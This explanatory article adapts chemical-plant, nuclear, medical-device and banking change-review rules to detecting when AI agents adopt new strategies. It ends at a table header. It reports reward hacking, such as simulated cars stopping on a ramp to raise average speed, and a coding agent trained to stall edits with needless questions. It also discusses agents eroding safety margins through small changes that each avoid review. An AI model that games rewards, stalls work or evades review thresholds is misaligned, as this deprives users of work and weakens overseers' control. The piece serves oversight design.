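# Triggering human review when an AI agent adopts a novel strategy

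## How chemical plants review changes, and why learning agents are harder

Management of change is a safety procedure from the chemical industry. Before a plant alters its equipment, materials or operating methods, somebody describes the change, people with the right expertise assess it, and someone with authority approves or rejects it. The procedure exists because plants that were safe as designed have had serious accidents after modifications. A similar worry applies to AI agents, which pursue a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or moving a machine. People may test an agent, accept the way it works, and later find that it works in a different way that nobody has examined.

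Suppose an agent books a company's business trips by searching for flights, comparing fares, reserving a seat and paying. Its policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that it uses to pick each action. Its strategy is its general approach, such as looking for one ticket that covers the whole journey and buying the cheapest that allows changes. The strategy can stay the same even though the actions differ from trip to trip. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including what the agent saw, what it did and, where available, its reasoning. Suppose the agent then starts buying separate tickets from different airlines for the two halves of a journey because the total is lower. The company saves money and most travellers arrive as before, but when the first flight is late, the second airline may owe the traveller nothing. Someone at the company would probably have wanted to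 hear about this new strategy before the agent made the first such booking.

### The bypass at Flixborough

The standard example of an unreviewed change is the explosion at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in the east of England, on 1 June 1974. The official account is *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the report of a Court of Inquiry that sat for 70 days and heard 173 witnesses.

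The plant made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. One section had six reactors in a chain, each 14 inches lower than the one before so that liquid flowed through them by gravity. The liquid was mostly cyclohexane, which behaves much like petrol, at 155°C and more than eight times atmospheric pressure. On 27 March staff found the fifth reactor leaking, and by the next morning they had traced the leak to a crack about six feet long. The managers met that day and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe, and restart. The court found that nobody at the meeting saw the connection as more than "a routine plumbing job".

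The job was harder than that because the openings were 28 inches across and the largest suitable pipe on site was 20. The two ends also sat at different heights, so the fitters welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg and fixed it between two expansion bellows, the flexible sections that let hot pipework move. Under pressure, a bent pipe between offset bellows tends to turn and push the bellows sideways, a load they are not designed to take. Staff checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size would hold the pressure, but they made no calculation for the bent one. They did not consult the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which warned clearly against this arrangement without proper support, and their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. They tested the assembly for leaks at 9 kg/cm², although the plant's safety valves opened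 only at 11. A test to the British Standard would have gone above 11 and, in the court's view, would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so averted the disaster.

The plant was running again by 1 April, and the bypass held for two months before giving way during a restart. The escaping vapour exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. The court found that the plant was well designed and blamed "a modification which destroyed its integrity". The trigger for the rupture is less certain. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* recounts a later theory that water mixed with the hot cyclohexane and vaporised, and experiments that Britain's Health and Safety Executive commissioned in 2000 confirmed that such mixing causes a sudden rise in pressure. The theory addresses only the trigger, so the court's criticism of the bypass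 still stands.

In *Flixborough*, a review forty years after the accident, Turney (2014) concluded that a change procedure combined with sound design standards would almost certainly have prevented it. That seems right, because replacing a reactor with a bent pipe is a change by any definition, and a reviewer would have asked for the missing calculations. But Turney also pointed to a second change at the works. The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had resigned early in the year and the company had not replaced him, so nobody on site was qualified to spot the problem. No one had proposed this change, and Turney doubted that even modern procedures would necessarily trigger a review of it.

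### The American rule, step by step

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made management of change a legal duty in 1992. Its explanation of the new rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), cited Flixborough as one of many incidents that had followed a change to a process. The current rule, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), deals with change in paragraph (l). The rule covers processes that involve listed dangerous chemicals above set quantities or, with some exceptions, at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid.

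OSHA requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. It added "procedures" to that list after Air Products, an industrial gas company, argued that a modified operating procedure deserved the same scrutiny as modified piping. This addition is relevant to AI because an agent's new strategy is more like a new operating procedure than a new pipe.

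The rule exempts only a replacement in kind from review, which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". The wording came from Exxon, which wanted to make clear that the new part need not be the same brand and model. A valve from another manufacturer with the right rating and materials would qualify, but the 20-inch dog-leg at Flixborough would not.

For everything else, the employer's procedures must address five matters before the change:

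1. the technical basis for it;
2. its impact on safety and health;
3. the modifications it requires to operating procedures;
4. the time period it needs;
5. who has to authorise it.

At Flixborough, the technical basis would have required a calculation for the pipe as built, and the safety review would have asked what would happen if the pipe failed while carrying hot cyclohexane. Under the third item, a review might have led to a lower pressure limit during start-up. At least one technician used to let the pressure rise slightly above its working level before venting it, which was harmless on the original plant but put extra load on a bypass of unknown strength. Having to state a time period would have made someone decide how long the bypass would stay. A form that needed the works engineer's signature would at least have drawn attention to the fact that the post was vacant.

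After a change is approved, the employer must inform and train operators, and any maintenance and contract workers whose tasks the change affects, before the affected part of the process starts up. OSHA insisted on including contractors because someone unaware of a change could cause an accident by working as before. The employer must also update the operating procedures and the process safety information, which is the written file on the plant's chemicals, technology and equipment. If a modification is large enough to require a change to that file, the employer must also carry out a separate safety review before start-up to confirm, among other things, that the construction matches the design.

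In guidance accompanying the rule, OSHA suggests that a checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a formal hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. Operators can adjust the process without review within the written limits on pressure, temperature and flow, but running it outside those limits is a change and needs review. Temporary changes also need review, and OSHA calls for a time limit on them because they tend to become permanent.

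### Three ways an agent's strategy can change

*Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), following an earlier survey, defines self-evolving agents as those that modify their parameters, context, tools or architecture using their own trajectories or feedback. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) both divide these changes by component into model, memory, tool and workflow. For a reviewer, it is more useful to ask whether a new strategy exists in the network's weights, in a store outside the weights, or only in the task at hand.

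The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and further training can shift the policy in every situation at once. Some companies train on live use. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company retrains its coding agent by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens rewarded behaviour. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from real users' sessions, turns them into reward signals, and can release a new version every five hours. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a summary of Cursor's post, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The training also unintentionally taught the agent to put off edits by asking needless clarifying questions. In the travel example, a reward for cheap trips could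 produce the two-ticket habit in the same way, and no one could point to where in the network the habit is stored.

An agent can also change while its weights stay fixed, by adding to its memory or to a library of skills. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists several designs that do this. ExpeL extracts reusable lessons from past attempts, Voyager accumulates small programs that it can combine later, and Agent Workflow Memory derives routines from earlier trajectories. The travel agent might save a note that separate tickets are cheaper, and consult it on every later trip. A stored record changes the agent's strategy only if the agent uses it again. *TimeSage-EV* (2026) tests agents on a recurring data-analysis task. In its test system, an accepted skill becomes a callable tool only from the next period onward, so it cannot affect the answer the agent is working on when it creates the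 skill. Such a delay would give a reviewer time to read the skill before its first use.

Search within a single task allows no such interval. An agent may try an approach, criticise the result, keep the criticism in the text it is working from, and try something else. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes these methods as changing behaviour in sophisticated ways without permanently changing the model. The travel agent might compare forty itineraries for one awkward journey, find the separate tickets and buy them within a few minutes. Afterwards, only the trajectory shows what happened. The same survey covers methods that update the weights during the task itself, so the routes overlap. A trick an agent finds by search can also become a stored skill, and the trajectories that use it can become training data.

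All three routes weaken the assurance a pre-release test can give. *Your Agent May Misevolve* warns that risks can emerge over time as an agent's components change, even without an outside attacker.

### Where the comparison with a plant breaks down

The largest difference is at the start of the procedure. *Introduction to Management of Change*, a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a process that starts when a person requests a change. Qualified reviewers, normally independent of that person, assess the change and then authorise, amend or reject it. The five matters in the OSHA rule also presuppose such a person, because somebody has to know about a change to state its technical basis. An agent that gradually starts buying separate tickets files no request, so people or software watching the agent must first detect the change.

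*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies system-safety engineering methods to AI, describes a scenario in which an agent's change of strategy could easily go unnoticed. A security agent flags conversations that contain terms chosen by its human controller. As it works, it learns that certain data patterns indicate bomb-threat planning better than those terms do, and it starts using the patterns instead. The new method may well be better, but the controller, unaware of it, may keep adjusting a list of terms that no longer determines what the agent flags.

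How much of a problem this is depends on how the agent arrives at the new strategy. The people who organise a training run could file a request for it, but they could describe only the data and the reward, not the strategy the agent will learn. A new skill is an identifiable file, so software can hold it back until someone has read it. If the agent finds a strategy by search in the middle of a task, there may be nothing to inspect except its actions, some of which it has already taken. In each case, a trigger has to replace the missing request. A trigger is a rule or detector score that sends the case to a reviewer. A gate is a trigger combined with a hold, so that the agent may not proceed with the change until someone approves it.

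Plants also fail to detect some changes, so their records are incomplete. OSHA tells employers to establish ways of detecting both technical and mechanical changes, including temporary ones. OSHA's *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion*, a handout produced under one of the agency's grants, recommends that every system have a category for anything that "feels" like a change but fits nowhere else. This is sensible advice for a plant, where the worker making a change can notice that feeling, but there may be no such person when an agent changes its strategy.

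The number of changes can also overwhelm reviewers. *Keys to Avoid Making A Dog’s Breakfast Out of Your MOC System* (Tew, Waugh and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure at Irving Oil's refinery in New Brunswick, Canada, where staff filed about 500 change requests a quarter, or between five and six a day. Although the refinery had 28 kinds of specialist reviewer, a few experts had to look at most of the requests, and the overload led to backlogs and "rubber stamping". Some changes went ahead before anyone approved them. The refinery also had no regular monthly audit to count changes that bypassed the system altogether, so the real total may have been higher.

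Cursor's five-hour cycle alone would produce nearly five new versions of one agent a day. Each version may contain many changes of strategy or none, so someone would have to check it. Search would add more cases. As an invented example, an agent that handled 1,000 tasks a day and took an unfamiliar approach in one in a hundred would give its reviewers ten cases a day, nearly twice the refinery's load. The true rate will vary a great deal with the work, but an organisation that sent every new strategy to a human would probably soon have reviewers who approve without reading.

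Plants limit the review load by exempting replacements in kind. The third difficulty with the comparison is that this exemption depends on a written design specification. Under the OSHA rule, the safety file must include process chemistry, the maximum intended inventory, materials of construction, the design basis of the relief system, and safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure, along with an evaluation of what happens when the process goes outside those limits. An engineer can check a new valve against that file to determine whether it is a replacement in kind. At Flixborough, the needed information was in the manufacturer's guide, but no one consulted it.

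An agent's behaviour rarely has a document of this kind behind it. Its instructions typically state a goal and some prohibitions, such as booking a trip under budget with no overnight flights. Booking two separate tickets instead of one satisfies these instructions. But they don't settle whether the two tickets count as a replacement in kind, because nobody wrote down that the traveller's protection against a missed connection was part of the design. The agent's weights produce its behaviour but don't record which parts of it people relied on.

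An organisation that wants to exempt routine variation from review therefore has to create the missing reference itself. The natural substitute is an approved baseline, which records the strategies people have already reviewed and accepted, along with the limits on their use. For the travel agent, the baseline might cover single tickets on any airline, with changes allowed, up to a set price. The agent could then switch airlines without asking anyone, much as an operator can adjust a temperature within its range, but its first pair of separate tickets would fall outside the baseline and need review.

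## Deciding which changes of strategy need review

Reviewers can compare an agent with an approved baseline, but they still have to decide how large a departure must be before a person looks at it. The travel agent's first pair of separate tickets is an easy case, because the traveller loses a protection. A new way of sorting fares, or a typical fare that rises by a few euros a week, is harder to judge. A material change is a departure from the approved baseline that is large or consequential enough to require review. Whoever runs the agent has to turn this definition into a test that people or software can apply.

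Regulators have written at least four kinds of test for deciding which changes need review. US chemical-plant rules test a change against a specification, and US nuclear rules require operators to assess a change's effect on risk. American guidance on medical devices and the European Union's AI Act let a manufacturer settle some changes in advance. EU banking rules set percentage thresholds. These tests can help define which changes of strategy a trigger should send for review, but they don't explain how to detect them.

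### Comparing the change with a specification

To apply the replacement-in-kind test to an agent, an organisation would have to list the features of each accepted strategy that people rely on. For the travel agent, the list might include the requirement that an airline rebook the traveller after a missed connection. This requirement is better than "buy one ticket" because it would let the agent combine two airlines that honour each other's connections but still rule out two unrelated tickets.

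Software could check many such lines with little computation, and two reviewers would usually reach the same answer. But the test covers only what the specification's author thought to include. Adding detail closes some of the gaps but also causes harmless variations to fail the test. If the specification named the airline, for instance, every switch of airline would go to a reviewer.

Plants make such false alarms cheaper by grading the review. Chevron once asked OSHA when changes to a facility become so extensive that it counts as a new one, and gave the example of a spare pump piped in parallel with an existing pump. The reply from OSHA (1996) sets out what amount to four levels:

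- A replacement in kind needs no management of change.
- A slight modification, meaning one that does not require a change to the plant's process safety information, goes through management of change but needs no safety review before start-up.
- A larger modification needs both. The employer may also have to repeat the process hazard analysis, a systematic study of what could go wrong, before the usual five years are up.
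- A new facility, physically separate from and independent of the existing ones, needs a complete hazard analysis before it starts.

A similar distinction between slight and larger modifications would work for an agent. If a reviewer can accept a new strategy under the limits already in the baseline, one qualified person and a short form may be enough. If accepting it means rewriting those limits, the organisation should also test the changed agent before putting it back into use.

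### Assessing the effect on risk

American nuclear plants use a test that depends less on the wording of a specification. Each plant has a final safety analysis report that describes the plant and its procedures and evaluates possible accidents. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, determines when the operator may depart from that description without first getting a licence amendment. Its definition of a change includes one that affects the "method of performing or controlling" a design function (eCFR, *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, text as of 9 July 2026). An agent's strategy is a method of performing a function, so the definition applies well to agents.

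The operator needs an amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications in the licence, or if it meets any one of eight criteria. Grouped together, they cover a change that would:

- make an accident in the report, or a malfunction of equipment important to safety, more than minimally more likely;
- make the consequences of either more than minimally worse;
- create the possibility of a different type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result;
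- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material;
- depart from the approved methods for analysing the plant's safety.

Separate tickets would meet the criterion about a different result, because a late first flight could leave the traveller stranded instead of rebooked. A reviewer could see this without a written rule about missed connections, provided somebody had worked out what happens when a flight is late. Meeting one criterion is enough to require review, so a lower average fare would not cancel out the new hazard.

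The regulation also applies to tests and experiments in which staff use equipment outside its design limits or in ways that conflict with the safety analysis. This is a useful precedent for agents that search for approaches within a task. An agent that tries an unfamiliar approach on a live booking is in effect running an experiment, even if it never uses the approach again.

Operators make most of these assessments themselves. When they conclude that a change does not need an amendment, they must keep a written evaluation explaining why, and at least every 24 months they must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary of such changes. An organisation running an agent could likewise record a reason for every departure it allows without review, so that auditors could later find the mistaken reasons.

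The test mainly requires a written analysis of how the agent's work can go wrong, since without one nobody can say whether an accident is of a different type. Even some nuclear plants lack an analysis in the right form. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, the commission has warned that the 50.59 criteria may not readily apply to plants whose licences rest more heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chances of many possible accidents. Someone who knows the work also has to judge each change, because the regulation does not define "minimal". An organisation might manage that for a few changes a week, but it could hardly do so for every unfamiliar trajectory.

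### Approving changes in advance

Reviewers can save time by approving a range of changes before they happen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI, through a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned modifications without a new application for each one.

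The FDA's guidance on AI for medical devices dates from 18 August 2025 and creates no legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding.

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to systems that keep learning. The relevant rules cover high-risk systems, including those for certain uses in employment, education and critical infrastructure, and the safety components of some regulated products. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. Point 23 of *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that affects the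 system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Paragraph 4 of *Article 43*, in the European Commission's text, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it by the time of the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. The explanatory *Recital 128*, also on the European Commission's site, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which is close to a definition of a change of strategy.

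The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments from July 2026, replaced paragraph 3 of Article 43 but left paragraph 4 unchanged, as the text on EUR-Lex shows.

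It is uncertain how much the exception for learning will cover. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, argues that changes from continued learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. But it finds the answer unclear in some ordinary cases, such as when an employer periodically retrains a recruitment tool on the latest twelve months of applications and slightly shifts its performance across demographic groups. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such questions. CERRE also observes that a provider can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which affects how often anyone has to repeat it.

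CERRE describes a general-purpose assistant that gains planning and tool use, then contributes to a high-risk activity although nobody deployed it for that. The Act's provision on changes of purpose assumes that someone deliberately chose the new purpose, so CERRE considers it poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour. General-purpose systems also tend to have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline for measuring a change.

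To use advance approval for an agent, an organisation would have to write the plan as a set of limits, because nobody can list strategies that the agent has not found yet. The travel agent's plan might allow any itinerary on which an airline must rebook the traveller, up to a set price and number of stops. The plan would also need a validation step. Software could run the tests on a retrained model or a stored skill before its first use. When an agent finds a strategy in the middle of a task, there may be time only to check the limits.

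### Setting a numerical threshold

Banks in the EU can get permission to use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. These estimates feed into risk-weighted exposure amounts, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. A model change that lowers these amounts saves the bank money but leaves it with less capital to absorb losses. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) therefore sorts changes partly by how much they lower these amounts.

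A bank needs permission to change a model if the change reduces risk-weighted amounts for credit risk by at least 1.5% across the whole group, or by at least 15% for the loans that the model covers. If a change falls below both thresholds but reduces the amounts for those loans by at least 5%, the bank must normally notify its supervisor two months ahead. It can report most smaller changes afterwards, at least once a year. Suppose a group has €200 billion of risk-weighted amounts and changes a model that covers €10 billion of them. A cut of €1 billion is 10% of the model's total but only 0.5% of the group's, so two months' notice is enough. If the model covered €30 billion instead, a 10% cut would remove €3 billion, or 1.5% of the group's total, and the bank would need permission.

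The bank has to calculate the effect for the same date and the same loans, so that a shift in its lending does not hide the effect of the new model. An organisation could compare the old and new versions of an agent in a similar way, by giving both the same tasks.

Only reductions count towards these thresholds, because an increase leaves the bank with more capital. For an agent, too, the organisation should choose a quantity whose fall means less protection, such as the time between connecting flights. Overall performance would be the wrong measure, because an agent can book cheaper and faster journeys by cutting connection times. The shorter connections may improve its performance score while causing travellers to miss flights.

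Some changes have no direct effect on the numbers, so the regulation also lists types of change that always need permission. If a bank is unsure how to classify a change, it must choose the highest category that could apply. These lists created a lot of work. In March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA) completed a revision for the Commission to consider. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) explains that the volume of material changes had strained supervisors and delayed improvements to the models, much as change requests overloaded the specialists at Irving Oil's refinery. In July 2026 the official text was still the 2015 version.

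Under the draft, adding or removing a risk factor would usually need only advance notice, unless the change crossed a threshold or significantly altered how the model ranked borrowers. Replacing a simple linear model with a neural network would need permission whatever the effect on capital. The EBA also distinguishes between changes that weaken a bank's own checks on its models and changes that strengthen them. A bank would have to give notice before removing a validation test without replacing it, but it could generally add a stricter test and report it afterwards. An organisation could adopt the same distinction for an agent that changes how it checks its own work.

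The draft has a separate test for using an existing model on new kinds of loan. The bank needs permission if it can't show that the model's data represents the new loans, or if they add 15% or more to the risk-weighted amounts the model covers. The equivalent for an agent is using a familiar strategy on unfamiliar tasks. Even if the strategy hasn't changed, the reviewers accepted it based on evidence from different tasks.

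### Novelty and consequence

A trigger that compares an agent's behaviour with earlier behaviour measures novelty, while the four regulatory tests are mainly about consequence. A familiar action can be dangerous and a new one harmless. Here are four examples for the travel agent.

| | Minor consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Buying a single changeable ticket within the price limit: no review | Cancelling a whole team's bookings: approval every time |
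| **New** | Sorting fares by arrival time instead of price: record it and check later | Buying two unrelated tickets for one journey: review before first use |

A list of forbidden or restricted actions would stop the agent from cancelling the team's bookings without approval. A novelty trigger probably would not, because after a few hundred cancellations another one looks normal, even if it strands the team. The trigger would catch the two unrelated tickets, but the list probably would not, because each purchase is an ordinary, permitted action. The danger comes from the combination, which nobody can list before thinking of it. An organisation therefore needs both controls. It should also keep dangerous actions on the restricted list when it accepts a strategy that uses them.

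Even if most new strategies turn out to be harmless, novelty is a reason to look at a strategy, because people know less about what it will do. But treating every doubtful case as serious, as under the banking rule, would overwhelm the reviewers of a busy agent. A reasonable compromise is to quickly assess the consequences of each new strategy and reserve the full review for those that might do real harm.

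Novelty also depends on what the organisation compares the agent with. The agent's own past is the easiest choice because the trajectories already exist. However, if the travel agent was buying separate tickets before monitoring began, the practice would count as normal. Any new habit that goes unnoticed for long enough will also count as normal.

Comparing the agent with human practice avoids this problem if the organisation knows what people actually do. The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, a guide to AI in healthcare, recommends recording care pathways as "work as is done" and defining the AI's role within them. But an agent may be valuable because it works differently from people. Few human bookers would compare forty itineraries for one trip, and reviewers would learn little from an alert each time the agent did so.

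Only the approved baseline records a decision to accept a strategy, so it makes the best reference for the trigger. Past behaviour and human practice can still help reviewers decide which departures to look at first. The York guide also suggests two types of limit that a baseline could contain. An AI system may cross a soft limit, which warns staff that they may soon have to take over, but it must never cross a hard limit.

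### Six changes in a warehouse

The four tests can give different answers about the same change. Imagine an agent that decides which orders each warehouse worker collects, when forklifts restock the aisles and which dock each lorry uses. The organisation has prepared the following for the four tests:

- The specification limits a worker's round to eight orders, and it requires aisle sensors to show that an aisle is empty before a forklift enters.
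- The risk analysis covers collisions in the aisles during the day shift, when colleagues are nearby to help.
- The advance plan lets the agent put up to twelve orders in a round, use any dock of the right height and restock at any time during the day shift.
- The threshold applies to the average gap between a worker leaving an aisle and a forklift entering it, which was ten minutes at the last approval. A fall of 15% or more needs review.

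In the table, "yes" means that the change needs review under that test.

| Change by the agent | Specification | Effect on risk | Advance plan | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a lorry to another dock of the same height | No | No | No | No |
| Increases a worker's round from eight orders to ten | Yes | No | No | No |
| Moves restocking to the night shift, with one driver working alone | No | Yes | Yes | No |
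| Restocks sooner, cutting the average gap to eight minutes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Restocks slightly sooner, cutting the gap by 3% | No | No | No | No |
| Uses workers' barcode scans instead of the sensors to decide that an aisle is empty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The larger round breaks the specification, but if workers can carry ten orders safely, it makes more sense to correct the specification than to waste a reviewer's time on a full review.

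Restocking at night keeps forklifts away from the workers, so the average gap between them grows and the change easily passes the threshold. But a driver who is injured while working alone may wait hours for help. Under the nuclear criteria, a change that makes the consequences of an accident worse needs review even if it makes collisions rarer.

When the agent cuts the gap to eight minutes, the forklifts still wait for an empty aisle and the restocking still happens during the day shift. The change satisfies both the specification and the advance plan. But a worker who goes back for a dropped item now has less time before a forklift arrives. Whoever wrote the plan allowed new restocking times without thinking about the gap, which is a danger with any broadly worded approval.

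The barcode scans are probably the most dangerous of the six. If a worker stands in an aisle without scanning anything, the agent will treat the aisle as empty. The average gap may stay the same, so the threshold may give no warning. The banking regulation deals with this weakness by listing changes that always need permission, and the warehouse could put any change to its safety sensing on a similar list.

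Assessing the effect on risk gives the most sensible answers here, but a person has to do it. Software can check the advance plan and the threshold. If the organisation reviews every change that falls outside the plan or crosses the threshold, a reviewer can apply the nuclear criteria to the night shift, the eight-minute gap and the barcode scans without reviewing the docks or the larger rounds. A real warehouse would be less tidy than this invented one, and a careless plan combined with a badly chosen measure could let a serious change through, so someone should also assess a sample of the changes that pass both checks.

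### When small changes add up

The 3% cut passes every test in the table, and so would another one the following week. Six such cuts would reduce the average gap to 10 × 0.97⁶, or about 8.3 minutes. That is almost 17% below the approved figure and would have needed review as a single change. After a year of weekly cuts, the gap would be about two minutes. Even without planning this, an agent rewarded for fast deliveries could keep making small cuts because each one helps a little.

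The 2014 banking regulation addresses a similar problem by forbidding a bank to split one material change into several smaller ones. Under the EBA's draft, a bank must add up the effects of modifications of the same nature, such as when it changes how it treats one type of collateral and later makes the same change for other types. The draft makes an exception for changes that take more than a year to introduce, if the bank notifies its supervisor of the phased plan. These rules work when someone can recognise the smaller changes as parts of one change, but when an agent drifts, there may be no plan connecting them.

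Under the nuclear regulation, the operator compares each new change with a safety report that already includes the earlier ones, which keeps the comparison up to date but lets the baseline shift. In 1999 the NRC's staff proposed to treat an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if, among other conditions, it was no more than 10% of the gap between the current level and a regulatory guideline. An NRC advisory committee objected that this figure was not sufficiently justified and asked for a fuller discussion of incremental changes.

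That discussion mattered because changes that each look minimal can together use up most of the original margin. If each change uses 10% of the remaining margin, the fraction left after *n* changes is 0.9ⁿ, which is 48% after seven changes and about 10% after 22. The outer limit still holds, since the consequences never reach the guideline.

A cumulative limit prevents this by measuring every change from a fixed point. In the warehouse, let *g₀* be the average gap when a person last approved the agent's schedule, and *gₙ* the average after *n* further changes. The agent then needs review as soon as

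(*g₀* − *gₙ*) / *g₀* ≥ 0.15,

however small the latest step was. With repeated cuts of 3%, the total is 14.1% after the fifth and 16.7% after the sixth, so the sixth cut would trigger a review. Only a person's approval should reset *g₀*. If software reset it after every change that passed, the agent could go on shrinking the gap indefinitely. Daily averages also fluctuate, and it takes statistical methods to tell a real decline from chance.

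The organisation would need a limit of this kind for every margin it cares about. Even then, an agent might shorten the gap, lengthen the workers' rounds and crowd the docks, each within its own limit. There is no obvious way to add these changes together on one scale. A cap on the total number of unreviewed changes since the last approval is crude, but it would at least make someone look at the combination.

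Small changes can also combine across systems. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The supplier of the scoring system recalibrates it under a pre-approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system then receives scores outside the range on which its supplier validated it, and its warnings may become less reliable even though nobody has altered it. Neither supplier has necessarily made a substantial modification. To notice the problem, the hospital would have to measure results of the whole process, such as how often staff reach a deteriorating patient in time.

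Regular reassessment offers some protection against accumulated changes that no limit covers. A chemical plant must renew its hazard analysis at least every five years, and OSHA's 1996 letter indicates that a modification may require renewal sooner. Five years would be far too long for an agent like Cursor's, which can change several times a day, so it would make more sense to reassess it after a set number of versions or completed tasks.

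## Measuring how far a policy has moved from an approved one

An approved baseline can include a stored copy of the policy that the reviewers accepted. After further training, software can run the old and new policies side by side and measure how much they differ, so nobody has to predict what a new strategy will look like. The comparison is simplest when the policy gives a probability for each action. For example, in one situation the approved warehouse agent might restock an aisle at once with probability 0.8 and wait with probability 0.2, while the retrained agent might restock at once with probability 0.2 and wait with probability 0.8.

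Most research on comparing a policy with an approved one concerns reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not want. Reviewers of new strategies have to look for more than reward hacking, but researchers can use it to test detectors because it provides cases in which they know the right answer.

### The cars that stopped merging

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They used policy networks of different sizes and nine rewards that only roughly matched the real goal. With five of the nine rewards, the agents ended up doing worse on the real goal, and in four of those cases the decline came abruptly as the networks grew.

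In one traffic task, cars on a ramp had to join a busy highway. The policy controlled the acceleration of some cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The real goal was a short average commute, but the agent's reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway a little. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp instead. The cars on the highway, which far outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room, so the average speed rose. But the people on the ramp were stuck, and the average commute grew longer.

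Someone monitoring only the reward would have seen an improvement. The change in strategy was also hard to predict from the smaller networks because it was so sudden. A trigger for cases like this has to be based on the behaviour itself.

### Comparing action probabilities

Pan and colleagues turned the problem into a test named Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not the best possible, and an unknown policy. Without seeing the true reward, it must judge whether the unknown policy is acceptable or problematic. Their detectors work in four steps:

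1. Run the unknown policy several times (five runs for traffic, 32 for the pandemic).
2. At regular intervals, record its action probabilities, *P*, and work out the probabilities, *Q*, that the trusted policy would give in the same situation.
3. Calculate the distance between *P* and *Q*.
4. Combine the distances from the whole run into one score, using either their mean or their range.

The detectors used two distances. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each policy with the average of the two, *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*):

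JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*), where KL(*P*‖*M*) = Σ *P*(*a*) log₂[*P*(*a*)/*M*(*a*)].

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the sum runs over all possible actions *a*. The second distance, in the squared form that Pan and colleagues give, is the Hellinger distance:

*H*²(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ (√*P*(*a*) − √*Q*(*a*))².

The Jensen-Shannon divergence and the squared Hellinger distance both equal 0 when the policies are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. For the warehouse agent that swaps the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, *M* is 0.5 for each action, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.2 × log₂ 0.4 + 0.8 × log₂ 1.6, or about 0.28. The squared Hellinger distance is 0.20.

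Researchers still use the first of these. *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) uses it to measure how far a robot's actions drift from those of human operators. The robot and the operators start from identical positions, so differences in starting position do not count as differences in policy.

### How well the detectors did

Pan and colleagues evaluated the detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. It is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for random guessing. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks policies, so someone still has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm.

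| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
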